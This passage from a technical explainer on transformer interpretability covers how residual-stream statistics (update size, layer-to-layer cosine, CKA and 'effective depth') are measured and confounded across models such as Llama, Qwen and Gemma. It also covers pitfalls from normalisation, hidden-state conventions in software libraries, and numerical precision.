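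Massive activations could distort some of the averages. Relative update size has no upper limit, so if the first token's norm jumps from 10 to 1,000 at one layer, its relative update size there is about 100. In a 200-token text, that token adds about 0.5 to the layer's average. Such a jump could produce a spike at an early layer, but it couldn't keep the average high throughout the first half of the model. It therefore doesn't explain the drop in the middle.

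Llama 3.1 8B and 405B follow much the same pattern. In Qwen 3, the contribution of later layers declines less, especially in the 14B model. Qwen 3 32B is a clear exception, because its early layers contribute less than its late ones.

### The same measurements in other model families

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (April 2026) repeats the two measurements on models from five families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The models read short stories about family relations. Each story ends just before a word like "niece" or "grandson", which the model has to work out from 2 to 10 stated relations, such as who is whose brother or father.

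In most of the models, later layers again made smaller updates relative to the stream. The updates were nearly perpendicular to the stream in the middle layers and pointed increasingly in its direction in later layers. The plots leave out the first quarter of the layers and the last layer because their updates are large enough to hide smaller differences. The replication supports the trend in the later layers, but it can't confirm the early phases that Csordás and colleagues describe. The nearly perpendicular updates in the middle layers are also a weaker pattern than the negative cosines in much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B.

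The main exception was Phi-1, where the cosine trend appeared to reverse. Phi-1.5 has the same number of layers and about the same number of parameters, so size and depth don't explain the difference. Training may explain it, because Microsoft trained Phi-1 mainly on Python code, and family stories may be unusual input for it. Testing Phi-1 on code would show whether the reversal comes from the model or the text.

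### Skipping a layer

A small update could still be important if later layers, or the final prediction, depend on it. To test this, Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B twice on the same text. In the second run they skipped one layer by passing its input straight to the next layer. They then compared the updates u_l of every later layer l with its updates ū_l in the second run:

‖u_l − ū_l‖ / ‖u_l‖

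They took the largest value over all tokens and problems because some layers may matter only occasionally. They also measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the updates of later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less but changed the predictions about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers do important work, each adjusting the prediction largely independently of the others.

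The size of the updates partly explains this result, since removing a short update usually changes the outputs of later layers less. The effect on the predictions is more surprising, because it means the output is sensitive to changes that barely affect the stream's direction.

Using the largest value strengthens the finding that late layers have little influence on later updates, since even the most affected token changed little. But a large maximum effect on the predictions shows only that a late layer matters for at least one token. The layer's effect on a typical token could be much smaller.

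To isolate a layer's effect on future tokens, Csordás and colleagues ran a variant of the experiment in which they skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely affected later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Information can move to a later position only through attention in the layers above, so the last layers have few opportunities to affect future tokens. But this can't fully explain the drop, because the drop begins near the middle of the model, where about 40 layers remain.

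The split was still clear in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen 3 32B again behaved differently. Its early layers hardly built on one another's results from earlier positions, but from around layer 40 the model used all of them.

These experiments suggest that cosine similarity alone does not reliably identify inactive layers. If a layer counted as idle whenever the cosine similarity between its input and output exceeded 0.95, almost every layer in all seven OPT models would be idle for a typical token. That can't be right, since the models do more than copy their input. Even at a cosine of 0.95, a layer's update must be at least 31% as long as the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rule would most likely select layers in the second half, and skipping those layers can change the prediction.

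### Reading predictions from middle layers

If the second half of the model mainly adjusts the prediction, a rough version of it should be visible by the middle. The logit lens tests this by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the state at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Csordás and colleagues compared the resulting probabilities with the final ones and counted how many of the top five tokens matched. On both measures, the predictions began to approach the final ones around the depth where the updates shrink and their cosine changes sign.

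Four changes at about the same depth make a real shift in the model's behaviour more plausible than the geometry alone would. But the logit lens can decode only information that is already in the form the output matrix uses, so it would miss the answer if a middle layer contained it in another form.

On the family stories in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, the lens began to give high probability to family words about two thirds of the way through the layers, but the exact depth differed between model families with similar architectures. In almost all the models, the last layers lowered the total probability of family words and made the prediction less certain. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens was right up to 50% of the time on the longest stories at a middle layer, compared with 10% at the end, where the model often predicted a blank. Part of that drop may come from the format,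 because the stories lacked the layout used in the model's training. Still, a layer near the end can change the answer completely instead of strengthening it.

### Do the statistics respond to harder problems?

Harder problems should require more computation, so comparing them with easier ones tests whether update size and direction measure computation. Csordás and colleagues looked for a shift towards later layers in mathematics problems of increasing difficulty and in questions that require several facts. They calculated a "depth score", an average of the layer numbers that gives more weight to layers with larger effects on future tokens, and found that it didn't rise with difficulty.

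Csordás and colleagues also replaced individual tokens' states with an average state, layer by layer, to find how deep into the model its output still depends on each token. On a simple arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B's output depended on all the tokens until about the middle of the model and on hardly any of them afterwards. The numbers used in later steps of the calculation did not matter any deeper into the model than those used in earlier steps. They infer that the model doesn't solve one step and then use the result to solve the next in a deeper layer.

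Experiments on family stories gave partly different results. They used causal patching, in which researchers run a model on two versions of a story that differ in one relation, then copy the state at one position and layer from the original run into the altered run. If the original answer returns, the copied state contained the information that distinguishes the two versions. In pretrained models, information about the altered relation generally spread to other positions at earlier layers for longer stories. Some larger models also reached plausible answers at earlier layers for short stories.

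The relative update size and the cosine between update and stream barely reflected these differences. Averaged over all tokens, updates in some middle and later layers seemed slightly larger for longer stories, but there was no such difference at the final token, where the model has to answer. The cosine was often closer to zero for shorter stories, which on the usual interpretation would mean that easier problems involve more new computation.

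The result was clearer after the researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. In almost all of them, updates were less aligned with the residual stream when stories were longer, which the paper takes as a sign of more novel computation. The statistic can therefore vary with difficulty, but it did so reliably only in models specialised for one task. The paper describes such measures as harder to interpret than the logit lens and causal patching.

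### What a deeper model does with its extra layers

A deeper model could use its extra layers for computations that a shallower one can't perform, or it could spread the same computations over more layers. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's. They measured the error as a fraction of the norm of the larger model's state.

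Predictions worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as from the middle of the smaller model to the middle of the larger one. If the larger model used its later layers for entirely new computations, the states of those layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one.

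They acknowledge that this rests on a single pair of models. The measure of error is also lenient, because a prediction can have a small error even if it captures only what all tokens have in common. The remaining error could contain what makes the larger model better. Csordás and colleagues analysed 132 models and found that deeper ones generally performed better, even after accounting for width.

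If the stretching interpretation is right, it is another reason that deep models have high cosines. Suppose the vector turns by 90 degrees in total, in the same plane and by the same amount at each layer. Each layer then turns it by 3.2 degrees in a 28-layer model and 1.9 degrees in a 48-layer model. The adjacent-layer cosine rises from 0.9984 to 0.9995, although the total turn is the same.

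## Normalisation layers, differing widths and the point of measurement

Two researchers can run the same text through the same model and plot different curves if they record vectors at different points. They might record the residual stream before a layer, between attention and the MLP, or after the layer. They might also record the normalised copy that enters a sublayer, or the output of the final normalisation.

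### One layer, six readings

In the four-coordinate example from the first section, the stream was (2, −1, 0, 1) before the layer and (2, 0, 1, 1) after it. Suppose that attention adds (0, 1, 0, 0), which makes the stream (2, 0, 0, 1), and the MLP then adds (0, 0, 1, 0).

| Vectors compared | Norm of the first | Norm of the second | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before and after the layer | 2.449 | 2.449 | 0.833 |
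| Stream before and after attention | 2.449 | 2.236 | 0.913 |
| Stream before and after the MLP | 2.236 | 2.449 | 0.913 |
| Before and after the layer, with RMSNorm, all gains 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.833 |
| Before and after the layer, with LayerNorm, all gains 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.949 |
| Before and after the layer, with RMSNorm, gains (1, 1, 3, 1) | 2 | 3.055 | 0.546 |

The norm is the same before and after the layer but smaller between the sublayers, because attention shortens the vector and the MLP lengthens it again. Each sublayer also turns the vector less than the whole layer does, so cosines plotted per sublayer tend to be higher than cosines plotted per layer.

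In the last row, the gain of 3 applies to the coordinate where the layer wrote its new value, and the angle between the two vectors grows from 34 to 57 degrees. A gain of 1/3 on that coordinate would instead raise the cosine to 0.903.

### What normalisation does to each statistic

Without gains, LayerNorm and RMSNorm give every vector a length of √d, so every growth factor measured after normalisation is 1. In Llama 2 7B, the gains rise with depth, so the normalised lengths would tend to rise too, even if the stream's own norm stayed constant.

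The gains and shifts have a large effect on length in some of Gupta and colleagues' models, although their paper describes the effect as marginal. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, where √d is 45.3, the average length after the normalisation before the MLP is only 13.8. In Pythia 6.9B, where √d is 64, the average length is 42.2 after the normalisation before the MLP and 79.7 after the one before attention.

LayerNorm sets the mean of a vector's coordinates to zero, but its gains and shifts can make the mean non-zero again. RMSNorm without gains divides the vector by its root mean square, which rescales the mean but preserves its sign and the vector's angle to the all-ones vector.

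RMSNorm without gains leaves cosines unchanged because it only rescales each vector. LayerNorm changes them if the coordinate means aren't zero. For two vectors x and y with means μ_x and μ_y and standard deviations σ_x and σ_y, the cosine after LayerNorm without gains and shifts is

(x · y − d μ_x μ_y) / (d σ_x σ_y)

which is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists of coordinates. If the mean accounts for a share p of both squared norms and has the same sign in both vectors, a cosine of s becomes (s − p) / (1 − p). In GPT-2 XL, p is about 0.04 on average, so a cosine of 0.95 would become 0.948. The effect is much larger in the four-coordinate example because the mean accounts for a sixth of the first squared norm and two thirds of the second.

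Normalisation also makes the update's relative size r and its cosine c with the stream redundant, because the adjacent-layer cosine s determines both. If two successive states have the same length, the triangle equations give r = √(2 − 2s) and c = −r/2. For example, an update half as long as the stream, with a cosine of 0.8 to it, strongly reinforces the existing direction. But after RMSNorm without gains, the difference between the two states has a relative size of 0.21 and a cosine of −0.11, which looks like slight erasure.

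### How far the gains turn a vector

Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between each stream vector and its normalised copy, and averaged it over tokens and layers:

| Model | Normalisation | Angle before attention | Angle before the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 30.5° | 32.7° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 49.1° | 52.8° |
| Pythia 1.4B | LayerNorm | 12.4° | 21.7° |
| Pythia 6.9B | LayerNorm | 11.0° | 28.7° |
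| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 19.6° | – |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | 17.1° | 23.5° |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 19.6° | 24.6° |

(The dash for GPT-J is there because its attention and MLP share one normalisation.)

In the Llama models, the gains cause all of this rotation, since dividing by the root mean square doesn't change a vector's direction. If a vector's squared length is spread evenly over its coordinates, the tangent of the angle of rotation equals the standard deviation of the gains divided by their mean. An angle of 19.6 degrees corresponds to gains whose standard deviation is about 36% of their mean. In GPT-2 XL, subtracting the mean turns a typical vector by about 11 degrees, so the gains and shifts must account for at least 19 degrees of the 30-degree rotation before attention.

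These angles compare a vector with its own normalised copy, not with the stream at another layer. But each layer has its own gains, so comparing normalised copies across layers can distort the measured change in the stream. Suppose a layer leaves the state (1, 1) unchanged, and the gains are (2, 1) before this layer and (1, 2) before the next. The normalised copies are then (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their cosine is 0.8, while the cosine between the states themselves is 1.

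The cosine between normalised copies also depends on how scaling is divided between the gains and the next weight matrix. This division is arbitrary because the matrix can offset a change in the gains. Sun and colleagues therefore leave the gains out of their equations and treat them as part of the next matrix. Measuring the stream itself, or normalising it without gains, is safer for comparing layers. To measure how different two states are for a particular sublayer, a researcher should apply its first matrix as well as the gains, for instance by comparing the inputs to its neurons.

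### The last hidden state in Hugging Face Transformers

Many researchers obtain the states from the "hidden states" output of the Transformers software library. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model outputs* describes this output as a list with one entry for the embeddings and one for the output of each layer. Despite this description, the last entry may not be h_L, the unnormalised stream after the last layer, because, according to the same page, some models normalise or otherwise process the last state before returning it.

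The library's original code for GPT-2 and Llama stores the stream before each layer, applies the final normalisation after the last layer, and then stores the result. For a 32-layer Llama model, the 33 entries are h_0 to h_31 followed by Norm(h_32), so the list doesn't contain h_32 itself.

Newer versions of the library use hooks, functions that record a layer's output as the model runs. A developer of the library, zucchini-nlp, explains that it then replaces the last recorded state with the normalised one, which is the right convention only for language models. Most of the library's vision models return the state before the last LayerNorm. The developer proposed making the replacement optional because some models that combine vision and language need the unnormalised state.

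The replacement creates a false jump at the end of a norm curve. Suppose the last layer does nothing at all, and the final normalisation has no gains or shifts. With the average norms that Gupta and colleagues measured, and ignoring GPT-2 XL's small coordinate mean, the last two entries would give these values:

| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the second-to-last entry | 237 | 12.1 |
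| Norm of the last entry, √d | 40 | 64 |
| Apparent growth factor | 0.17 | 5.3 |
| Apparent relative update size | 0.83 | 4.3 |
| Apparent cosine between update and stream | −1 | 1 |

The last layer seems to remove most of the stream in GPT-2 XL and to amplify it fivefold in Llama 3 8B. The actual jump would differ, because the norm near the end of a model is usually not the average over all layers, and because of the gains. The gains also turn the vector, which distorts the apparent angle. If the last layer turned the vector by 15 degrees and the gains turned it by another 20 in an unrelated direction, the apparent angle would be about 25 degrees.

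The residual stream can really change at the point where the library's list switches from unnormalised to normalised vectors. Sun and colleagues found that the last of the 64 sublayers in Llama 3 8B cancels the massive activations, so the first token's norm falls between h_31 and h_32, where the list makes that switch. In Llama 2 7B, the cancellation happens one layer earlier, so it is visible in the unnormalised entries.

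Shibata, Yano and colleagues, in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, report that the angle between states is also disproportionately large in or around the final layer of many open-weight models, and that it grows during pretraining. A plot that used normalised last entries could show a similar pattern, because the normalisation gains start out equal and diverge during training. Anyone repeating the measurement should therefore compute the last angle from the unnormalised h_L.

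A hook on the last layer can record h_L directly. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* describes how the library attaches such hooks to each layer. Comparing the hook's vector with the last entry of the list shows whether that entry has been through the final normalisation. Comparing the entry with the library's separate "last hidden state" output is less reliable, since both can be normalised or both unnormalised. According to the forum thread *Last hidden state vs pooler output in CLIPVisionModel*, in the vision part of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the library applies a LayerNorm to the first token's vector only when it computes a summary of the image.

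Other software makes the choice explicit. For example, Modular's *ReturnHiddenStates* has separate options for every token's states before and after the final normalisation. The difference can also cause errors when a program passes states from one model to another. *Fix: don't apply post layernorm in SiglipVisionTransformer* stopped a text-generation server from applying a LayerNorm to the image vectors it passed to LLaVA-NeXT, because that model takes unnormalised vectors.

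The logit lens needs the same care, because on the last entry it would apply the final normalisation, including its gains, a second time.

### Pre-norm, post-norm and normalised outputs

The position of the normalisation also determines what the stream's statistics can show. In the following table, F is a sublayer and h is the stream before it:

| Design | Stream after the sublayer | What sets the stream's length | What sets the length of the added vector |
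|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm, as in GPT-2 and Llama | h + F(Norm(h)) | The sum of all outputs | The sublayer |
| Post-norm, as in BERT | Norm(h + F(h)) | The normalisation and its gains | The sublayer |
| Normalised output, as in OLMo 2 | h + Norm(F(h)) | The sum of all outputs | The normalisation and its gains |
| Normalised input and output, as in Gemma 3 | h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | The sum of all outputs | The normalisation and its gains |

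In a post-norm model, subtracting one state from the next doesn't recover the sublayer's output. Suppose the sublayer adds a vector as long as the stream and at right angles to it, so r is 1 and c is 0, and the normalisation then shrinks the sum back to the old length. The difference between the recorded states is 0.77 times as long as the old state and has a cosine of −0.38 with it. The negative cosine comes entirely from the rescaling, so a researcher interpreting updates in such a model should record the sublayer's output before the addition.

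Google's Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, normalise each sublayer's output to nearly the same length for every token. If a sublayer adds a vector of length 10 to one token's stream of norm 50 and to another's of norm 100, the relative update sizes are 0.2 and 0.1. The difference comes from the norms of the streams, not from the length of the sublayer's output before normalisation. Differences in update length between layers mostly reflect the normalisation's gains. The direction of the update can still vary.

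OLMo 2 is also an exception to the rule that a sublayer receives only the stream's direction. Its sublayers take the unnormalised stream as input, so the stream's length can affect what they compute. In attention, for example, a token with a longer vector can contribute more to the weighted sum. Gemma 3 normalises each sublayer's input as well as its output, so the rule still holds for that model.

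### Weight rewriting in TransformerLens

TransformerLens is a library for studying the internal computations of language models. By default, its HookedTransformer loader rewrites a model's weights in ways that preserve the predicted probabilities. For models with LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean from everything that writes to the residual stream, namely the embeddings and the final matrices and biases of the sublayers, so the coordinate mean of every state is zero. The predictions don't change because LayerNorm would have removed the mean anyway. In models with RMSNorm, removing the mean would alter the computation, so the library skips this step.

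Centring reduces the squared norm by d μ². This lowers the norm of an average GPT-2 XL state by about 2%, and the change is much smaller for the other LayerNorm models in Gupta and colleagues' study. In the four-coordinate example, the states before and after the layer both have a norm of 2.449. Centring lowers these norms to 2.236 and 1.414 respectively, so the growth factor falls from 1 to 0.632. The cosine between the states rises to 0.949, the same value as after LayerNorm without gains.

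The loader also folds the normalisation gains and shifts into the matrices that follow. This doesn't change the stream, but it changes measurements taken after normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, the normalised vector then has a length of 40 at every layer, whereas in the original model the normalised vector that enters attention has an average length of 21.4. Researchers who need the original values can load the model without this processing.

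### Vectors with different numbers of coordinates

The cosine between a vector with 96 coordinates and one with 192 is undefined, because the dot product pairs each coordinate of one vector with a coordinate of the other. Padding the shorter vector with zeros or truncating the longer one produces a number, but that number depends on the order of the coordinates, which is arbitrary.

Suppose the state at one layer is (3, 4) and the state at the next is (3, 4, 0). Appending a zero to the first state gives a cosine of 1. If we reorder the second layer's coordinates to (0, 3, 4) and reorder all the later weights to match, the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine is 0.48.

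Width can vary within a model, as it does in Swin, an image transformer that works in stages. Its smallest standard version starts with 96 coordinates per vector and doubles the width three times, to 768. Each time, it also merges every four neighbouring vectors into one, so the new vectors do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones.

Some language models save parameters by making their embeddings narrower than their hidden states. The ALBERT configuration listed by EIR, a machine-learning toolkit, has 30,000 vocabulary entries, 128 coordinates per embedding and 4,096 per hidden state. The embedding table and the matrix that widens its vectors have about 4.4 million parameters in total, whereas a table of 4,096-coordinate embeddings would have about 123 million. The widened embedding is the natural choice for h_0 because it has the same number of coordinates as the later states.

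CLIP has separate encoders for images and text. Hugging Face's *CLIP* explains that the model projects both outputs to the same number of dimensions before taking their dot product. In one version, the image encoder outputs 768 coordinates, and a user in *How to get an embedding of size 512 using CLIP* had to load a version of the model that includes the projection to get 512. Training optimises the projected vectors for this comparison, so their cosine is meaningful.

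In encoder-decoder models, such as those used for translation, the encoder and decoder have separate residual streams. The decoder starts from its own token embeddings and receives the encoder's output through attention. The cosine similarity between the encoder's last state and the decoder's first therefore doesn't measure a layer's effect, even if both states have the same width. The Transformers library returns the two sets of states separately.

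The simplest of the three valid ways to handle differing widths is to compare states only within a stage or stream of constant width. This preserves the usual meaning of the cosine but leaves out the change in width, where the model may reorganise its information most.

A researcher can also fit a linear map from one layer's states to the other's and measure its prediction error, as Csordás and colleagues did between two models. The error excludes any rotation, stretching or other linear change the map can learn, so a good fit means only that the second layer's states can be predicted linearly from the first's. The result can depend on which layer is used to predict the other, because a map from 96 coordinates to 192 can reach only a 96-dimensional part of the larger space. The researcher also needs to measure the error on examples not used for fitting, because with 500 tokens and 768 input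 coordinates, a linear map can usually fit even random targets perfectly.

CKA can compare layers of different widths because the size of its tables of dot products depends only on the number of examples. It ignores rotation and overall scale, and it doesn't show which directions changed. Small samples can inflate it. Random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular, so two unrelated sets give similar tables. With 768 random coordinates per vector, CKA is about 0.89 for 100 examples and about 0.07 for 10,000. For a model like Swin, which merges vectors, each example could be an image's average vector instead of a single token.

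A norm can be computed for a vector of any width, but wider vectors have larger norms if their coordinates have the same typical size. At a root-mean-square coordinate of 1, a vector with 96 coordinates has a norm of 9.8 and one with 768 has a norm of 27.7. Dividing each norm by √d, where d is the width, removes this difference. Width also affects comparisons between models. GPT-Neo 1.3B's average norm is 67 times that of Llama 3 8B, but its typical coordinate is about 95 times as large because its residual stream has half as many coordinates.

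A cosine can be computed between any two layers of equal width, but a direction may not mean the same thing at both. Within one residual stream, each layer adds its output to the existing vector, which gives the coordinates a common reference, but later layers may still use a direction differently from earlier ones. If a learned matrix connects two stages of equal width, it could rotate every vector, and a low cosine might then reflect only a change of axes.

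### Rounding

Models often run in 16-bit number formats, which are too coarse for some of these statistics. According to a comment in the code of *Annotated LLama*, RMSNorm needs 32-bit numbers rather than float16 for numerical stability. The largest number float16 can store is 65,504, so the square of any coordinate of 256 or more is too large. Massive activations can easily reach that size.

The bfloat16 format has a much larger range than float16 but fewer significant digits. Between 0.5 and 1 it can store only multiples of 1/256, so a cosine of 0.999 rounds to 1 and the Block Influence becomes 0. Between 512 and 1,024 it stores only multiples of 4, so adding 1 to a coordinate of 1,000 has no effect. Converting the stored states to 32-bit numbers makes the cosine calculation more accurate, but it can't recover updates that rounding has removed.

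### A reporting checklist

A published curve should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it:

- Reading point: where in the layer the vector comes from, how many readings there are per layer, and whether the last one comes before or after the final normalisation. The name and version of the software help here.
- Normalisation: which design the model uses, whether the vectors include gains and shifts, and whether the software rewrote the weights.
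- Tokens: the text, its length, the positions included, and in particular whether the first token is among them.
- Averaging: whether the statistic comes from individual tokens or from averaged vectors, whether the summary is a mean or a median, and which mean vector, if any, the researcher subtracted.
- Precision: the number format in which the model ran, and the format used to compute the statistics.

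## Comparing a trained model with reference cases

A similarity of 0.95 between two layers is hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained model would give. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) added enough random noise to two copies of an image network to dominate their weights, then compared the copies' first layers on 20 images. The CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. The noisy networks scored so highly because even a random first layer preserves similarities between the input images. When Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of each table of dot products that was predictable from the images, the scores fell to 0.43 for the noisy pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

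Language models can show the same reversal. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 and reports higher CKA similarity between the untrained versions than between the trained ones. The paper attributes this to a few coordinates with very large values.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline". They shuffle the examples in one of the two sets, so that the pairs no longer match, and recompute the score. For ordinary CKA, the score that remains is inflation caused by small samples. Debiased CKA averages zero after shuffling, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026).

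The similarity between two layers of one model can easily exceed a shuffled baseline, because the later state contains the earlier one. A harder test is to compare the model with a randomly initialised copy, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends for interpretability findings in general. Another is to compare the model's similarity with the value calculated for an idealised stream whose contents are known.

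### Effective depth

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein use both tests. They average each passage's token vectors at every layer, which gives layer l a table H_l with one row per passage. They then compute the CKA between all pairs of layers and average it over the L − k pairs that are k layers apart:

ρ(k) = (CKA(H_1, H_(1+k)) + … + CKA(H_(L−k), H_L)) / (L − k)

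The averages for all distances go into a single number, the effective depth:

D = L / (1 + 2 · ((1 − 1/L) ρ(1) + (1 − 2/L) ρ(2) + … + (1/L) ρ(L − 1)))

Statisticians use this formula to estimate the number of independent observations equivalent to a series of correlated ones. The numerator L is the number of states, excluding the embedding. In the denominator, the 1 is each layer's similarity to itself, and the factor of 2 counts every pair in both directions. The weight 1 − k/L falls with distance because fewer pairs of layers are far apart. D equals L if all the states are unrelated (every ρ is 0) and 1 if they are all the same up to rotation and scale (every ρ is 1).

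The weights cancel the division by L − k, so effective depth simplifies to 1 divided by the average CKA in the full L × L table of layers, including each layer's comparison with itself. An effective depth of 2 means an average CKA of 0.5, and 1.25 means an average of 0.8.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses the same name for something else, the layer where the cosine between update and stream turns positive, or where logit-lens predictions approach the final ones. Its results for Qwen2.5 models mostly fall between 0.6 and 0.97 of the total depth. They aren't comparable with Gahtan and colleagues' scores, which are between 0.02 and 0.05 of the total depth for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

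### The score for unrelated updates

The idealised stream is a sum of updates that all have the same covariance Σ and are uncorrelated between layers. Gahtan and colleagues call such updates orthogonal, but being uncorrelated is a stronger condition than being at right angles. For example, if one layer writes a passage's topic along one direction and the next layer copies it to a perpendicular direction, the two updates are at right angles but perfectly correlated across passages.

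The state after layer j contains j updates and shares i of them with the state after an earlier layer i. The covariances of the two states are therefore jΣ and iΣ, and the covariance between them is iΣ. This gives

CKA(H_i, H_j) = i² / (i · j) = i / j

For three layers, the three pairs have CKAs of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3. The full table adds up to 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6, its average is 6/9, and the effective depth is 1.5. For L layers, the average is (L + 1)/(2L), so

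D = 2L / (L + 1)

At L = 32 this is 64/33, or 1.94, and it stays below 2 for any number of layers. A model whose 32 layers each add something entirely new would therefore have an effective depth of less than 2. This is why Gahtan and colleagues say that a low score does not show that layers are unused.

They also used simulated data to check that the score can rise. It was 99.6% of the maximum for 32 states constructed to be orthogonal to one another, but only 26% for 32 random, independent states, because the CKA expected by chance with 10,000 examples and 1,024 coordinates is about 0.09.

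The same reference gives an expected CKA for successive layers:

| Layers | Average CKA between successive layers, unrelated updates | Reference effective depth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.81 | 1.85 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 1.94 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 1.97 |

An average of 0.95 would be high for a 12-layer model, but almost exactly what unrelated updates would produce in a 64-layer one.

### Sixteen models

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen decoder-only language models on 10,000 passages of educational web text, each up to 512 tokens long. They report each model's gap, the percentage by which its effective depth falls below the reference. Because effective depth can't be less than 1, the largest possible gap for a 32-layer model is 48%.

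| Model | Layers | Effective depth | Gap | Gap with all token vectors rescaled to equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, five sizes | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% | 30–42% |
| OLMo 2, three sizes | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.5, five sizes | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% | 43–45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | −18% | 34% |

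All sixteen models except Gemma 3 12B fall below the reference, so their states are more alike than they would be if their updates were unrelated.

The last column shows how much the results depend on a few tokens with massive activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's norm reaches 310 times that of other tokens, so it strongly affects a passage's average. That token is the same start marker in every passage, so centring would remove its contribution if all passages had the same length. But its contribution to the average is five times as large in a 100-token passage as in a 500-token one, so passages of different lengths could still differ along its direction after centring.

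Rescaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging moves Gemma 3 12B from 18% above the reference to 34% below it. Removing the direction of greatest variance at each layer puts it 31% below. A third control, which uses only the second token of each passage, also puts Gemma well below the reference, although the paper gives both 41.6% and 35.3% for what appears to be the same measurement. All sixteen models are below the reference under the first two controls, and all except the six-layer Pythia 70M are below it under the third.

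Gahtan and colleagues think the differences between families reflect their design and training. But rescaling the tokens removes most of these differences, and every model with more than 12 layers then has a gap between 34% and 45%. Effective depth also depends on the text used. In a side test on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B had an effective depth of about 1.1 instead of 1.47, which would put it close to OLMo 2.

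Gemma's exceptional score also seems to depend on long training. An untrained Gemma 3 4B had a gap of 44%, and small Gemma models trained briefly from scratch had gaps of about 41%. Switching off the normalisation of attention queries and keys in the trained 4B, 12B and 27B models, without retraining, raised their scores to between 47% and 66% above the reference. This normalisation therefore appears to suppress the anomaly.

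The software may also introduce a small error. Gahtan and colleagues use the list of hidden states returned by the Transformers library, and the last state in that list has probably been through the final normalisation. This would affect about 6% of the entries in the table for a 32-layer model and 28% for Pythia 70M.

### Matched references

The reference assumes equally large updates and no embedding, and real models violate both assumptions. Gahtan and colleagues therefore recalculated it for each model with more realistic inputs. For Llama 3.1 8B, their reported gaps imply these values:

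| What the reference includes | Effective depth |
|---|---|
| Equal, unrelated updates | 1.94 |
| Measured update sizes | 2.49 |
| Measured update sizes and the embedding | 2.49 |
| Measured update sizes, the embedding and average similarities between updates | 1.06 |
| The real model | 1.48 |

Including the measured sizes widens the gap for Llama and raises Gemma's reference to about 4.5, compared with a measured 2.3. Gemma is therefore no longer an exception, and all sixteen models are below this reference. Unequal updates and a persistent embedding can't explain why real models score so low.

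Once the calculation includes the similarities between updates, the reference falls below the measured score for every model. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that correlated updates largely explain the gap. The correlations are large enough to explain it, but the calculation overshoots by 40% for Llama and 89% for Gemma. The calculation uses only one average similarity for each distance between layers, which evidently leaves out something that keeps the real states apart.

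Correlated updates also don't mean that the layers repeat the same computation. Rotation doesn't change CKA, so two layers that write the same distinctions between passages in different directions would get a perfect score, even if later layers use those directions for different purposes. Averaging over a passage removes most of what distinguishes its tokens. The average is probably closer to the passage's subject and style, which many layers' updates are likely to reflect. The test on second tokens avoids this averaging and still finds a gap, but a second token has only one earlier token for context.

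### The same architectures with random weights

The correlations remain when the weights are random, so training does not appear to cause them. Gahtan and colleagues measured nine of the architectures with random weights and found that effective depth divided by the number of layers differed from the trained value by at most 0.018. They conclude that architecture and initialisation largely determine the size of the score.

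Dividing by the number of layers makes the differences look smaller than they are. For a 24-layer model, the whole range from the minimum to the reference is only 0.038, so 0.018 is almost half of it. Multiplying by the number of layers makes this easier to see:

| Model | Trained | Random weights | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.08 | 1.5 | 1.92 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.94 |
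| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.47 | 1.11 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.97 |

Randomly initialised models also fall below the reference, so a gap isn't evidence that a model has learned redundant layers. Training lowers the score in Qwen3.5 2B and raises it in Llama. For each of seven architectures, five random initialisations gave nearly identical scores, so chance differences between them are too small to explain these changes. But Llama's rise may come mostly from its first token. When the token vectors are rescaled, the trained model's gap is 41%, close to the random version's 43%.

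Random models can have high CKA even when their updates are nearly perpendicular to the stream. Random matrices change the directions of vectors but roughly preserve the distances between them, and CKA depends only on those distances.

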